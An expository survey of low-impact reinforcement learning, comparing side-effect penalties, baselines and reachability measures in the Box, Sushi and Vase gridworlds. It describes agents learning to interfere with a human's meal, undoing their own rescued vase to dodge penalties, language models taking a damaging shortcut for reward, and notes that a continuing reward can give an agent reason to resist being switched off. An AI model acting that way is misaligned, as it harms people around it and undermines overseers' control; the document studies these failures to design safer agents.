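# Stepwise inaction baselines and interference incentives in low-impact reinforcement learning agents

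## How a penalty for side effects is built

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward is a number that a designer ties to a task, for example by adding points for reaching an exit and subtracting a few for every second spent. It usually leaves out almost everything else in the surroundings, and the agent will tend to wreck something left out if doing so gains it even slightly more reward. Researchers call such damage a side effect, which is a change that the agent causes but its task does not require. To deter side effects in general, without listing forbidden acts, some researchers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with how much the agent has disturbed its surroundings. An agent with such a penalty is called a low-impact agent. Measuring disturbance requires a reference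 for how things would have been anyway, and a badly chosen reference can give the agent bad habits that it did not have before.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, give two household examples of what the penalty should achieve. In the first, an agent has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Walking around the vase takes slightly longer. In the second, the agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. An agent guided only by the task reward breaks both the vase and the eggs, and neither can be undone. A good penalty deters the agent from breaking the vase, because that damage is avoidable, but still lets it break the eggs the task requires. A flat ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette, however large the reward for making one.

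A designer who foresees that the agent might break the vase can manually add a penalty for breaking it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that a room contains many other things the agent could damage, from electrical sockets to walls, and that it may not be feasible to list them all. The paper also argues that we should expect unplanned changes to be bad on average, because the current state of the room may already reflect what people want.

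### States, actions and values

The usual model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in a state $s$, which describes everything that matters, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. The agent picks an action $a$, such as a step to the left. The world then moves to the next state, which may depend partly on chance, and the agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions.

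Most tasks take many steps, so the agent tries to maximize the discounted sum of its future rewards. A reward that arrives after $k$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts as about 0.37. The value function $V(s)$ is the largest discounted sum the agent can expect from state $s$ onward. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity if the agent first takes action $a$ and then acts optimally. Q-learning, which many experiments in this field use, estimates Q-values from experience and favours the action with the highest one.

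The no-op action, written $\varnothing$, means doing nothing for one time step, as if someone had switched the agent off for that step. The baseline policy represents what happens by default, and usually consists of repeated no-ops.

### A price on disturbance

With these terms the penalised reward at time $t$ is

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \, d(s_t; s'_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the present state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state, and $d$ is the deviation measure, which gives the distance between them. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the agent weighs deviation against task reward. At $\beta = 0$, the agent considers only task reward. As $\beta$ rises, it gives up more task reward to avoid the same deviation, until at some point its best plan is not to do the task at all.

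The formula does not define what is "necessary" for a task; it only weighs reward against penalty. Breaking the vase saves a few steps, so a modest $\beta$ is enough for the penalty to exceed the gain. Breaking the eggs earns the whole reward for the omelette, so the agent still breaks them at the same $\beta$. A large enough reward would therefore outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, guard against this in a utility function of the same form, $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the task, $R$ the penalty and $\mu$ the weight. They put a ceiling on $u$, preferably one that the agent can easily come close to, and leave $R$ unbounded.

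How to set the weight is still an open question. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) treats it as a separate design problem, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. A designer can choose the other two components, the baseline and the deviation measure, separately. Krakovna and colleagues argued that earlier methods had combined them badly.

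Side-effect penalties took shape over about three years. Amodei and colleagues listed side effects among five practical research problems and suggested an "impact regularizer", a general penalty for changing the environment. The version they called very naive penalized distance from the initial state. A better one compared the future under the agent's policy with the future under a very passive policy, although they noted that suddenly stopping would not be passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. Armstrong and Levinstein used as their baseline a world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. They proposed describing that world with millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues replaced the lists of variables with a measure of which states the agent could still reach. Turner,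 Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, then introduced a baseline that restarts at every step, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted it in a 2019 revision of their paper. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still subtracts a penalty, defining utility as the outcome minus $\beta$ times the rate of harm relative to a reference action.

### Three baselines

Some changes in the world, such as people eating lunch or clocks running, happen whether or not the agent acts. Without a baseline for what happens by default, the penalty would count these changes along with the agent's own effects, which would give the agent a reason to interfere with them.

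Suppose a robot starts work at noon in a room with a running clock, a cup on the table and an open window. One time step lasts a minute. In the first minute the robot puts the cup on the shelf, and in the second it shuts the window. At 12:02 the candidates for the baseline state look like this:

| | Clock | Cup | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 12:02 | shelf | shut |
| Starting-state baseline | 12:00 | table | open |
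| Inaction baseline | 12:02 | table | open |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | 12:02 | shelf | open |

The starting-state baseline is $s_0$, the state in which the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state that would result if the robot had done nothing for the full two minutes after $s_0$, so the clock has advanced but the cup is still where it started. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would result if the robot had done nothing for only the last minute, starting at 12:01 with the cup already on the shelf. This state differs from the present one only in the window. A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), calls the last two ways of applying a baseline policy initial mode and stepwise mode.

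Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about what keeps the world in good order. Under the starting-state baseline, the initial arrangement does. Under the inaction baseline, the processes already running at the start do. Under the stepwise baseline, order depends on processes that keep responding to what the agent does, as the people around a robot would. An agent needs only a memory of the starting state to use the first baseline. For either inaction baseline, it must work out what would have happened if it had done nothing, which usually takes a simulator or a learned model.

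### Three measures of deviation

A plain distance between two states is the obvious deviation measure, but it depends on how the designer describes the states. Amodei and colleagues observed that a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on the description. Distance is also symmetric, so breaking a vase that would have survived incurs the same penalty as saving a vase that would have broken. Later measures use what the agent can still do in the environment instead of a description of the environment.

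The penalty is built on reachability, $R(x;y)$, which is the highest probability, over all policies, that an agent in state $x$ ever gets to state $y$. In a deterministic environment, this is 1 if a route exists and 0 otherwise. A version with discount factor $\gamma$ also accounts for time, so that $R(x;y) = \gamma^N$ if the quickest route takes $N$ steps. Reachability then falls slightly when the agent moves farther from a state, whereas without discounting only irreversible changes matter.

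**Unreachability** asks one question, whether the agent can get back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s;s') = 1 - R(s;s').$$

**Relative reachability** puts the question for every state $x$ in the set $S$ of all states. It averages how much harder each has become to reach than it was from the baseline, and ignores any that have become easier:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big).$$

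**Attainable utility** replaces target states with goals of any kind. The designer supplies a set of $n$ auxiliary reward functions, and $V_i(s)$ is the most that an agent in state $s$ could collect under function $i$. The measure averages the changes, and gains count as much as losses:

$$d_{AU}(s;s') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|V_i(s') - V_i(s)\big|.$$

Krakovna and colleagues work through relative reachability in a world with two vases and a task of doing nothing. It has four states: both vases whole ($s_1$), only the first broken ($s_2$), only the second broken ($s_3$), both broken ($s_4$). An agent in $s_1$ can reach all four. Once it has broken the first vase, it can reach only $s_2$ and $s_4$, so $s_1$ and $s_3$ are gone. With $s_1$ as the baseline state and no discounting, the deviation is

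$$d_{RR}(s_2;s_1) = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 + 0 + 1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the agent then breaks the second vase, it can no longer reach $s_2$ either, and the deviation rises to $\tfrac{3}{4}$. Unreachability, by contrast, stays at 1, because $s_1$ was already out of reach after the first vase broke. A penalty based on unreachability therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking the second vase once it has broken the first.

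Relative reachability grows with the damage, but each additional broken vase adds less to it. In a larger world of this kind, each broken vase removes half of the states that are still reachable, so the deviation after $k$ broken vases is $1 - 2^{-k}$, and the tenth vase adds less than a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value access to them, with weights that the agent might learn from human feedback. This could restore some of the difference between breaking a few vases and breaking many.

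For attainable utility in the two-vase world, suppose one auxiliary reward function pays 1 per step while the first vase is whole, and another does the same for the second vase. At $\gamma = 0.99$ an intact vase is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ under its own function. Breaking the first vase takes one value from 100 to 0 and leaves the other alone, so the deviation is 50. That figure depends on the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues, who introduced the measure, therefore rescale it. They compare Q-values for an action with Q-values for the no-op,

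$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

and divide by $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing for now. In the two-vase world this gives 99/200, close to the one half from relative reachability. The rescaling also makes the weight easier to interpret. In their experiments the goal pays 1 and ends the episode, after which no auxiliary goal is attainable, so the rescaled penalty for finishing is exactly 1. With a weight above 1, finishing is a net loss and the agent never does it.

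The auxiliary functions need not resemble anything a person cares about. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, using thirty by default, and reported that five were enough for the agent to avoid side effects. They take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue quite different goals tend to rise and fall together.

### The Box world

The standard test of these measures comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a collection of small grid environments. In this test, a box stands between the agent and the goal, and the agent can push the box but cannot pull it. The agent receives 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step. On the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner, where the box stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right, into the open. The agent cannot see a second score, the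 performance function, which measures what the designer wanted. This score equals the reward, minus 10 if the box ends in a corner or minus 5 if it ends against a wall.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) reports that the shortcut earns 45 in visible reward and 35 in hidden performance, while the detour earns 43 in both. The two-point difference in visible reward is enough to lead modern language models to the shortcut as well. Gallego had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash plan routes from a description that left out any safety objective. When the models reviewed their own attempts by visible reward alone, both settled on the shortcut, and one of the rules they wrote for themselves was "Never move away from the goal's direction." With a one-bit warning after each dangerous step, both typically found the detour. A general penalty is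 an attempt to remove the need for someone to supply that warning.

An unreachability penalty fails in this world because it treats pushing the box to the right the same as pushing it into the corner. Both pushes are irreversible. After the push to the right, the agent can walk round and push the box back to its old place, but it then stands on the wrong side of the box and cannot return to where it began. Both pushes therefore make the starting state unreachable and incur the maximum penalty of 1. If we count the penalty once per push, the shortcut is worth $45 - \beta$ and the detour $43 - \beta$, so the agent prefers the shortcut at every $\beta$ up to the point where it would rather not move the box at all.

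This defect is insensitivity to magnitude. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to break an egg to make an omelette. Breaking the egg loses the agent its entire reward for reversibility, so it would lose no more by setting the kitchen on fire. Relative reachability gives the two pushes different penalties. With the box in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any state that has the box elsewhere, while a box in the open can still be moved to many places. The agent prefers the detour when $\beta$ times the difference in penalty exceeds the two points that the shortcut saves.

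The experiments in the 2019 revision support this. Krakovna and colleagues trained Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes and scaled the results so that the corner scored 0 and the detour scored 1. Under all three baselines, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1, and agents with unreachability scored 0. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 and chose one by its score on the hidden performance function. A real designer could not consult that function, so this procedure makes every penalty look better than it would in practice. The result for unreachability is therefore stronger evidence against it, since none of the eight values raised its score above 0.

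The 2020 experiments used the highest $\beta$ at which the agent still completes its task, a rule that a designer could follow, and the earlier pattern held. A reward for reversibility kept the agent from hitting a vase on its path when a harmless route existed, but in the Box world the agent still caused one side effect per episode, the same as with no extra reward. The experiments also included puzzles with several boxes and coins. The coins vanish when the agent picks them up, so the task itself is irreversible, and the reversibility agent pushed boxes against walls to reach the coins sooner. It caused two side effects per episode with two boxes and three with three boxes. Another agent received an extra reward for staying able to carry out possible later tasks, which is closely related to relative reachability. It caused no side effects in the Box world or the two-box puzzle when the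 program computed that reward exactly. When a neural network approximated the reward, the agent averaged 0.22 side effects per episode in the Box world and 0.53 in the two-box puzzle. The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle, where the approximation averaged 1.04.

Nothing in the Box world moves unless the agent moves it. The starting-state baseline and the inaction baseline are therefore the same state, and the experiment can't be used to compare them. Adding a single conveyor belt would make the baselines differ, because the belt would move objects even if the agent did nothing.

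## The sushi belt: a penalty that rewards interference

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry human. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduced this version. The paper is the 2019 revision, under a new title, of their first one. The belt moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and if the dish reaches the end, the human eats it. The agent's task doesn't involve the dish. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and loses no points for moving. It can go left and then down, which leaves the dish alone, or step into the dish's square, which removes the dish from the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

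The designer wants the agent to let the human eat, and an agent rewarded only with the 50 points has no reason to interfere. In the Box world, by contrast, the ordinary agent does the damage and the penalty should prevent it. The Future of Life Institute describes an earlier version of the Sushi world as a test for bad incentives that the penalty itself might introduce. That version had no reward, and the agents had trouble converging on a stable policy in it, according to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the 2019 results on DeepMind's safety research blog. The researchers added the goal square to solve this. Turner and colleagues built a similar test with a pallet.

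### Why the agent takes the dish

Suppose the penalty is relative reachability with the starting-state baseline. At the start the dish is whole, and the agent can reach many states that contain it. Once the human has eaten the dish, the agent can no longer reach any of those states, and it is penalized for each one. The penalty doesn't depend on who caused the loss, so the agent is penalized as much when the human eats the dish as it would be for destroying the dish itself. It can avoid most of this penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the human eats it.

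A cut-down version with three states gives an idea of the sizes. The dish is on the belt, off the belt or eaten. From the belt it can get to either of the other two states in one step, and from off the belt the agent can put it back in one step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula for relative reachability gives these deviations (they are an illustration, and do not come from the experiments):

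| Baseline state | Present state: dish eaten | Present state: dish off the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Dish on the belt (starting-state baseline) | 0.663 | 0.007 |
| Dish eaten (inaction baseline, after the meal) | 0 | 0.007 |

In the top row, the agent's penalty when the human eats the dish is about a hundred times its penalty for taking the dish. With the inaction baseline, the human also eats in the imagined world where the agent did nothing. States with an uneaten dish can't be reached from that world either, so the penalty for the meal falls to zero. The agent still gets a small penalty for taking the dish, because from a state where it holds the uneaten dish, it needs two steps to reach the state in which the human has eaten.

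The stepwise inaction baseline also removes the penalty for the meal. When the human eats, the dish is gone in both the current state and the baseline state, because the human would still have eaten it if the agent's last action had been a no-op.

Both routes earn 50 points in the same number of steps, so any difference in penalty determines which one the agent takes, even when $\beta$ is very small. This version of the world can therefore show which route a penalty pushes the agent toward, but not how much task reward the agent would give up to reach the dish.

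### The 2019 experiment

Krakovna and colleagues trained tabular Q-learning agents, which store a separate value for each state-action pair instead of using a neural network. They combined the three baselines with three measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They tried each measure with and without discounting, and had the last two count either losses alone or both losses and gains. Excluding undiscounted attainable utility, which did not converge, they had 24 penalties.

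Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. The researchers lowered the share of random actions steadily from 100% to zero over the first 9,000 episodes, and for the last 1,000 the agent always took the action it rated highest. For each penalty, they chose $\beta$ as in the Box world, from the same eight values and by the same hidden score, averaged over the last 100 episodes. They averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds.

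The agent had to learn reachability as it went along. The program starts by treating each state as reachable only from itself. When the agent moves from one state to another, the program connects every state known to lead to the old one with every state known to follow from the new one, and records any shorter routes this creates. The method assumes that an action always has the same result. The researchers supplied a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing (the no-op), so the experiment tests the choice of baseline under the assumption that somebody can compute it.

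On the scaled performance function, a score of 1 means the agent left the dish alone and 0 means it took the dish. The agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it was indifferent between the routes and mostly happened to take the harmless one. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, while every penalty scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline. Neither discounting nor the choice between counting losses and counting all changes made much difference.

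So the penalty made the agent behave worse than it would have without one. The choice of $\beta$ can't explain this, since even the best of the eight values left the score at 0.

### Unreachability escapes by accident

Unreachability was the only starting-state penalty that did not lead the agent to take the dish. It measures only whether the agent can return to the exact state in which it began, which is never possible in the Sushi world. The belt moves after the first action, and even an agent that removes the dish cannot restore the original arrangement, with the dish at the start of the belt and the agent in its old place. The penalty is therefore 1 at every step on either route. Like a movement penalty, this constant penalty can make the agent hurry, but it cannot make one of two equally long routes more attractive.

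*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* comments that unreachability avoids interference here "arguably, for the wrong reason". Krakovna agreed in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, calling the result an artefact of the gridworld. A slightly different world would probably reverse it. Suppose the dish stands on a table and the human eats it after a few minutes. An agent that takes the dish away can later put it back and return to the starting state, but an agent that lets the human eat it cannot. The unreachability penalty would then be lower for the agent that takes the dish.

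Krakovna and colleagues argue that existing methods for keeping the starting state reachable give agents a reason to interfere. In the Sushi environment, agents interfere under two other measures with the starting-state baseline, but not under the measure closest to those existing methods. The argument seems right to me in substance, but in this environment it is supported by reasoning rather than a measured result.

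### What counts as interference

Krakovna told AXRP that for a while she could explain interference only by pointing to examples, and that a definition took longer. It appeared in the 2020 paper on future tasks, where Krakovna and colleagues define interference as a departure from the baseline policy for some purpose other than the current task. To test for it, they set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$ that is supposed to keep it careful. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

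$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right].$$

There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ earns more than the baseline policy $\pi'$ from the initial state:

$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

An agent with no task reward should have no reason to act. In the Sushi world, we can test this by removing the 50-point reward and checking whether the agent would still be better off walking to the belt. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline it would, so the agent has an interference incentive. The result no longer depends on whether the two routes to the goal are equally long.

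The definition covers welcome interventions as well as unwelcome ones. Taking the dish away from the human would count as interference even if the fish were spoiled. Krakovna and colleagues accept this because they see the baseline policy as representing what happens by default. Default outcomes may well be bad, but in their view the agent does not cause them, so they are not its side effects. A designer who wants the agent to prevent food poisoning has to make that part of the task.

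### A reward for possible future tasks

The 2020 paper derives its auxiliary reward from a reason for caring about side effects at all, which is that we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A broken vase matters because a later task might be to put flowers in it. At each step, the program imagines that the current task ends with probability $1-\gamma$ and that an unknown new task $i$ begins in whatever state the agent has left behind. The new task is to reach a goal state $g_i$, and it pays 1 on arrival. As long as the current task lasts, the auxiliary reward in state $s$ is

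$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\,(1-\gamma) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s),$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$. The factor $1-\gamma$ drops out in a state that ends the current task. In a deterministic world, $V_i^*(s) = \gamma^{N_i(s)}$, with $N_i(s)$ the number of steps from $s$ to the goal. Krakovna and colleagues give every state the same probability of being the goal.

If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, this becomes the reward for reversibility. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues thought that reversibility might still cover more cases, because a robot in a museum would need a separate future task for every statue it should not knock over. But the possible goals already include the starting state, with all the statues upright, and every other state with a given statue intact. The objection is stronger when the program can consider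 only a sample of the goals.

On its own, this reward again gives the agent an incentive to stop the human from eating the sushi, because some future tasks need the dish. Maximizing empowerment, an older measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states, creates the same incentive.

Krakovna and colleagues show the problem in a world with two states. The agent starts in $x_0$. Action $a$ leads to $x_1$, from which there is no way back, and action $b$ keeps the agent in $x_0$. The baseline policy always takes $a$. We can think of $x_0$ as the state with the dish and $x_1$ as the state after the meal, so that the agent has to act in order to prevent the meal. Their algebra shows that staying in $x_0$ earns more than following the baseline policy whenever

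$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the incentive disappears only if the task of reaching $x_1$ is at least ten times as likely as the task of reaching $x_0$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it has to be at least a hundred times as likely.

### The filter

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add a reference agent. The program runs the baseline policy from the starting state for as many steps as the real agent has taken, which gives a baseline state $s'_T$. It then imagines two agents with the same future task, one starting from $s_T$ and the other from $s'_T$. Whichever gets to the goal first has to wait there, and the reward comes only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent $n'$, then in a deterministic world the value of the task is

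$$V_i^*(s_T,s'_T) = \gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \min\big(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'}\big).$$

The agent thus receives the smaller of the two values. If the reference agent has let the human eat the sushi, it can never complete a task that requires the sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

The paper gives the two-state example only in symbols and does not work it through with the filter. The table below shows the results of the paper's formulas for $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta = 1$ and two equally likely future tasks. All four totals omit the first state's auxiliary reward, which is the same for both policies.

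| Policy | Value of task $x_0$ | Value of task $x_1$ | Total auxiliary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in $x_0$, no filter | 1 | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| Baseline policy, no filter | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Stay in $x_0$, with filter | 0 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| Baseline policy, with filter | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |

Each total is 0.9 times the average of the two task values. Without the filter, an agent that stays put keeps both tasks possible and earns nearly twice as much as the baseline policy. With the filter, the task of reaching $x_0$ has no value under either policy, because the reference agent has moved on to $x_1$. Staying put then only leaves the agent one step away from $x_1$, which reduces its reward by a tenth.

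Proposition 2 of the paper generalises the result. In a deterministic environment, $W_\pi(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$ for every policy $\pi$, where $\pi'$ is the baseline policy. This holds whatever the value of $\beta$ and however likely each future task is. The agent always receives the smaller of the two values, so it can never earn more on a future task than the reference agent could earn alone. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns that maximum on every task at every step.

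The guarantee holds only for the auxiliary reward by itself. When the agent also has a task reward, the two together can still produce unwanted behaviour.

### How the filter relates to relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues note that in deterministic worlds the filtered reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The reason is an identity about minimums:

$$\min\big(\gamma^n,\gamma^{n'}\big) = \gamma^{n'} - \max\big(\gamma^{n'}-\gamma^n,\,0\big).$$

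The last term, averaged over all goal states, is the relative reachability penalty. The term before it is what the reference agent could achieve. If the baseline policy runs from the start of the episode, the real agent cannot influence that term, so it does not affect the agent's choices.

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent does influence the baseline state, which is now one no-op away from the agent's own previous state. If the agent has already taken the dish off the belt, the reference agent also has an uneaten dish. Both can then complete sushi tasks, which raises the reward, so the agent again has an incentive to take the dish. Relative reachability avoids this problem because it subtracts losses and never rewards the agent for what the reference agent can do. Another NeurIPS reviewer observed that the stepwise baseline does not fit the paper's formalism, which needs a baseline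 policy independent of the agent's own. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to run the baseline policy from the start anyway, because some effects are delayed.

The penalty also has to compare the current state with the baseline state goal by goal. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if it measured only a drop in total empowerment, gains would cancel losses. An agent that replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase might have just as many options as before, and would incur no penalty when the vase broke.

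### When chance decides

Proposition 2 does not extend to worlds with chance events. Appendix C of the paper gives an example in which a human walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how the filter fails here. It assumes a future task that needs the vase intact and ignores discounting. The paper's algorithm samples random events separately for the real agent's world and the reference agent's. If the real agent does nothing, both vases survive with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If it blocks the human, its own vase is safe and the probability rises to 0.9. Blocking the human therefore earns more reward than doing nothing, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere.

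The remedy in Appendix C is to compare the agent with one specific alternative history instead of an average over many. In a simulation, a random seed fixes every chance event in advance. If both worlds share a seed, the human knocks over the vase in both or in neither. Doing nothing then preserves the future task with probability 0.9, and so does blocking the human, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a stricter definition, under which the baseline policy must be optimal for each seed. They say it is unclear how to implement this outside a simulation, where no one can rerun events with the same random outcomes. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna called the solution "not very satisfying" and said she would like to see more work on it.

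### The 2020 experiment

For the experiments in the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues changed the Sushi world so that the route past the dish is longer than the direct route to the goal. An agent that takes the dish now gets its task reward later, which means that interference has a price. They counted how often per episode the agent interfered, averaged over the last 1,000 of 50,000 episodes:

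| Auxiliary reward | Interference per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Reversibility | 0 |
| Future tasks without filter, exact | 1 |
| Future tasks with filter, exact | 0 |
| Future tasks without filter, neural network | 0.64 |
| Future tasks with filter, neural network | 0.05 |

The exact agent without the filter went out of its way to take the dish in every episode, which is stronger evidence than the tie in the 2019 version. The reversibility agent again passed only because it could never return to the starting state. The result also does not depend on a hidden score, because the 2020 experiments set $\beta$ by a rule that a designer could follow.

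The filter did not need a perfect model of the no-op. The agent estimated the outcome of doing nothing from the times it had tried it, and assumed the state would stay the same in states where it had not. Krakovna and colleagues report similar results with an exact model.

The neural network in the last two rows estimates how quickly the agent can get from any state to any goal. It is small, with one hidden layer of 30 units in each of its two parts. Errors in its estimates probably explain why the unfiltered agent sometimes left the dish alone and why the filtered agent still took it in about one episode in twenty. Proposition 2 applies only to exact values, not to estimates that contain errors.

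In the test worlds where nothing moves by itself, the reported number of side effects was the same with and without the filter, so the protection against interference did not make the agent less careful there. The NeurIPS reviewers worried about the simple gridworlds, the all-or-nothing future tasks and the restriction to deterministic environments. They agreed to accept the paper after the authors' reply, and one considered the conceptual analysis, rather than the experiments, its main contribution.

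## The rescued vase: why each action is compared with doing nothing

The inaction baseline removes the agent's reason to take the sushi, but it causes a different problem when the task is to take something off a belt. In Krakovna and colleagues' demonstration, the Vase world, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The episode lasts 20 steps and the agent loses no points for moving, so it has plenty of time left after earning its reward. The designer wants it to save the vase and then stay put. An agent with no impact penalty nearly always does so, and scores 0.98 out of 1 on the hidden performance function.

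With the inaction baseline, the agent usually takes the vase off the belt, collects the 50 points, and puts the vase back so that it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, meaning that the agent undoes the result of its own task to return to the baseline state. Turner and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a robot that rescues items someone has thrown away by mistake. The robot saves a vase, collects its reward, and then disposes of the vase anyway.

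### Why the agent puts the vase back

In the imagined world where the agent did nothing, the vase is broken. As long as the real vase is whole, the two worlds differ, and the agent receives a penalty for that difference at every step until the episode ends. The agent has already received its reward and will keep it even if it breaks the vase.

Suppose the agent saves the vase at step 2 and loses 2 points at every step where the vase's condition differs from the baseline. It loses points at 19 steps if it keeps the vase safe, but at only 5 if it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after step 6. The last column shows the penalties for the same choices when the agent instead loses points once for each action that changes what happens to the vase.

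| Behaviour | Penalty at every later step | One penalty per action |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Save the vase and keep it | 50 − 38 = 12 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Save the vase and put it back | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 4 = 46 |

Changing the weight $\beta$ would not help, because the vase in this example breaks at every positive penalty. Putting the vase back on the belt avoids 14 penalties, which is worth doing however small each penalty is. If the penalty rises above 10 points per step, even a brief rescue incurs more penalty than reward, so the agent leaves the vase on the belt. A longer episode would increase the total penalty for keeping the vase.

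The problem arises because the reward does not fully capture the reason for the task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out that designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt, when they actually want a consequence of the task, such as an unbroken vase. They cannot reward every such consequence, so most go unrewarded, and the agent gains by undoing any that the penalty counts as a deviation.

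Offsetting can do more harm outside a gridworld, where people adapt to what the agent has done. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that reversing a change from long ago may hurt people who have since made decisions based on it. The inaction baseline doesn't reflect those decisions, because in the imagined world the change never happened.

### Paying for the result

One remedy is to change the task reward and keep the inaction baseline. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding every state in which the task is complete, for example with 1 point whenever the vase is intact. This works only if the reward exceeds the penalty. In the illustration above, an agent that received 3 points per step for an intact vase and lost 2 in penalties would gain a point at each step by leaving it alone.

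*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* raises three objections. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage in the states it is rewarded for maintaining. Some tasks have no distinct finished state, and the agent earns reward bit by bit instead. An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

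### One penalty for one action

Turner and colleagues changed the baseline instead. To write the difference down, let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state at time $t$ if the agent follows its own policy for the first $k$ steps and then does nothing. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the inaction baseline and the stepwise inaction baseline give these total penalties:

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(s_t; s_t^{(0)}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(s_t; s_t^{(t-1)}\big).$$

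The first sum always compares back to the start of the episode, while the second compares back only one step. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it is penalized for the difference between doing that and doing nothing at that moment. At the next step, the vase is off the belt in both the real world and the imagined one, so the agent receives no further penalty for it. Because the penalty comes at the same moment as the reward, the agent can weigh one against the other.

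Putting the vase back now gets its own penalty, because the vase would have stayed safe if the agent had done nothing. The program has to look more than one step ahead to include the later breakage in this penalty. Krakovna and colleagues do this with inaction rollouts, which are simulated runs of no-ops from the real state and from the baseline state.

Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline because it does not penalize the agent repeatedly for a single action and never penalizes it for doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the baseline for the same reasons.

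### The results

The 2019 experiment tested eight deviation measures with each baseline, using the same training procedure as in the Sushi world. All eight led the agent to keep the vase under both the stepwise inaction and starting-state baselines. The result does little to recommend the starting-state baseline, because penalizing the loss of the starting state gives the agent a reason to take anything off the belt. This saves a vase that is about to break, but it also wrongly takes sushi from a human who is waiting for it. Of the three baselines, only stepwise inaction gave good results in both worlds with all tested forms of relative reachability and attainable utility.

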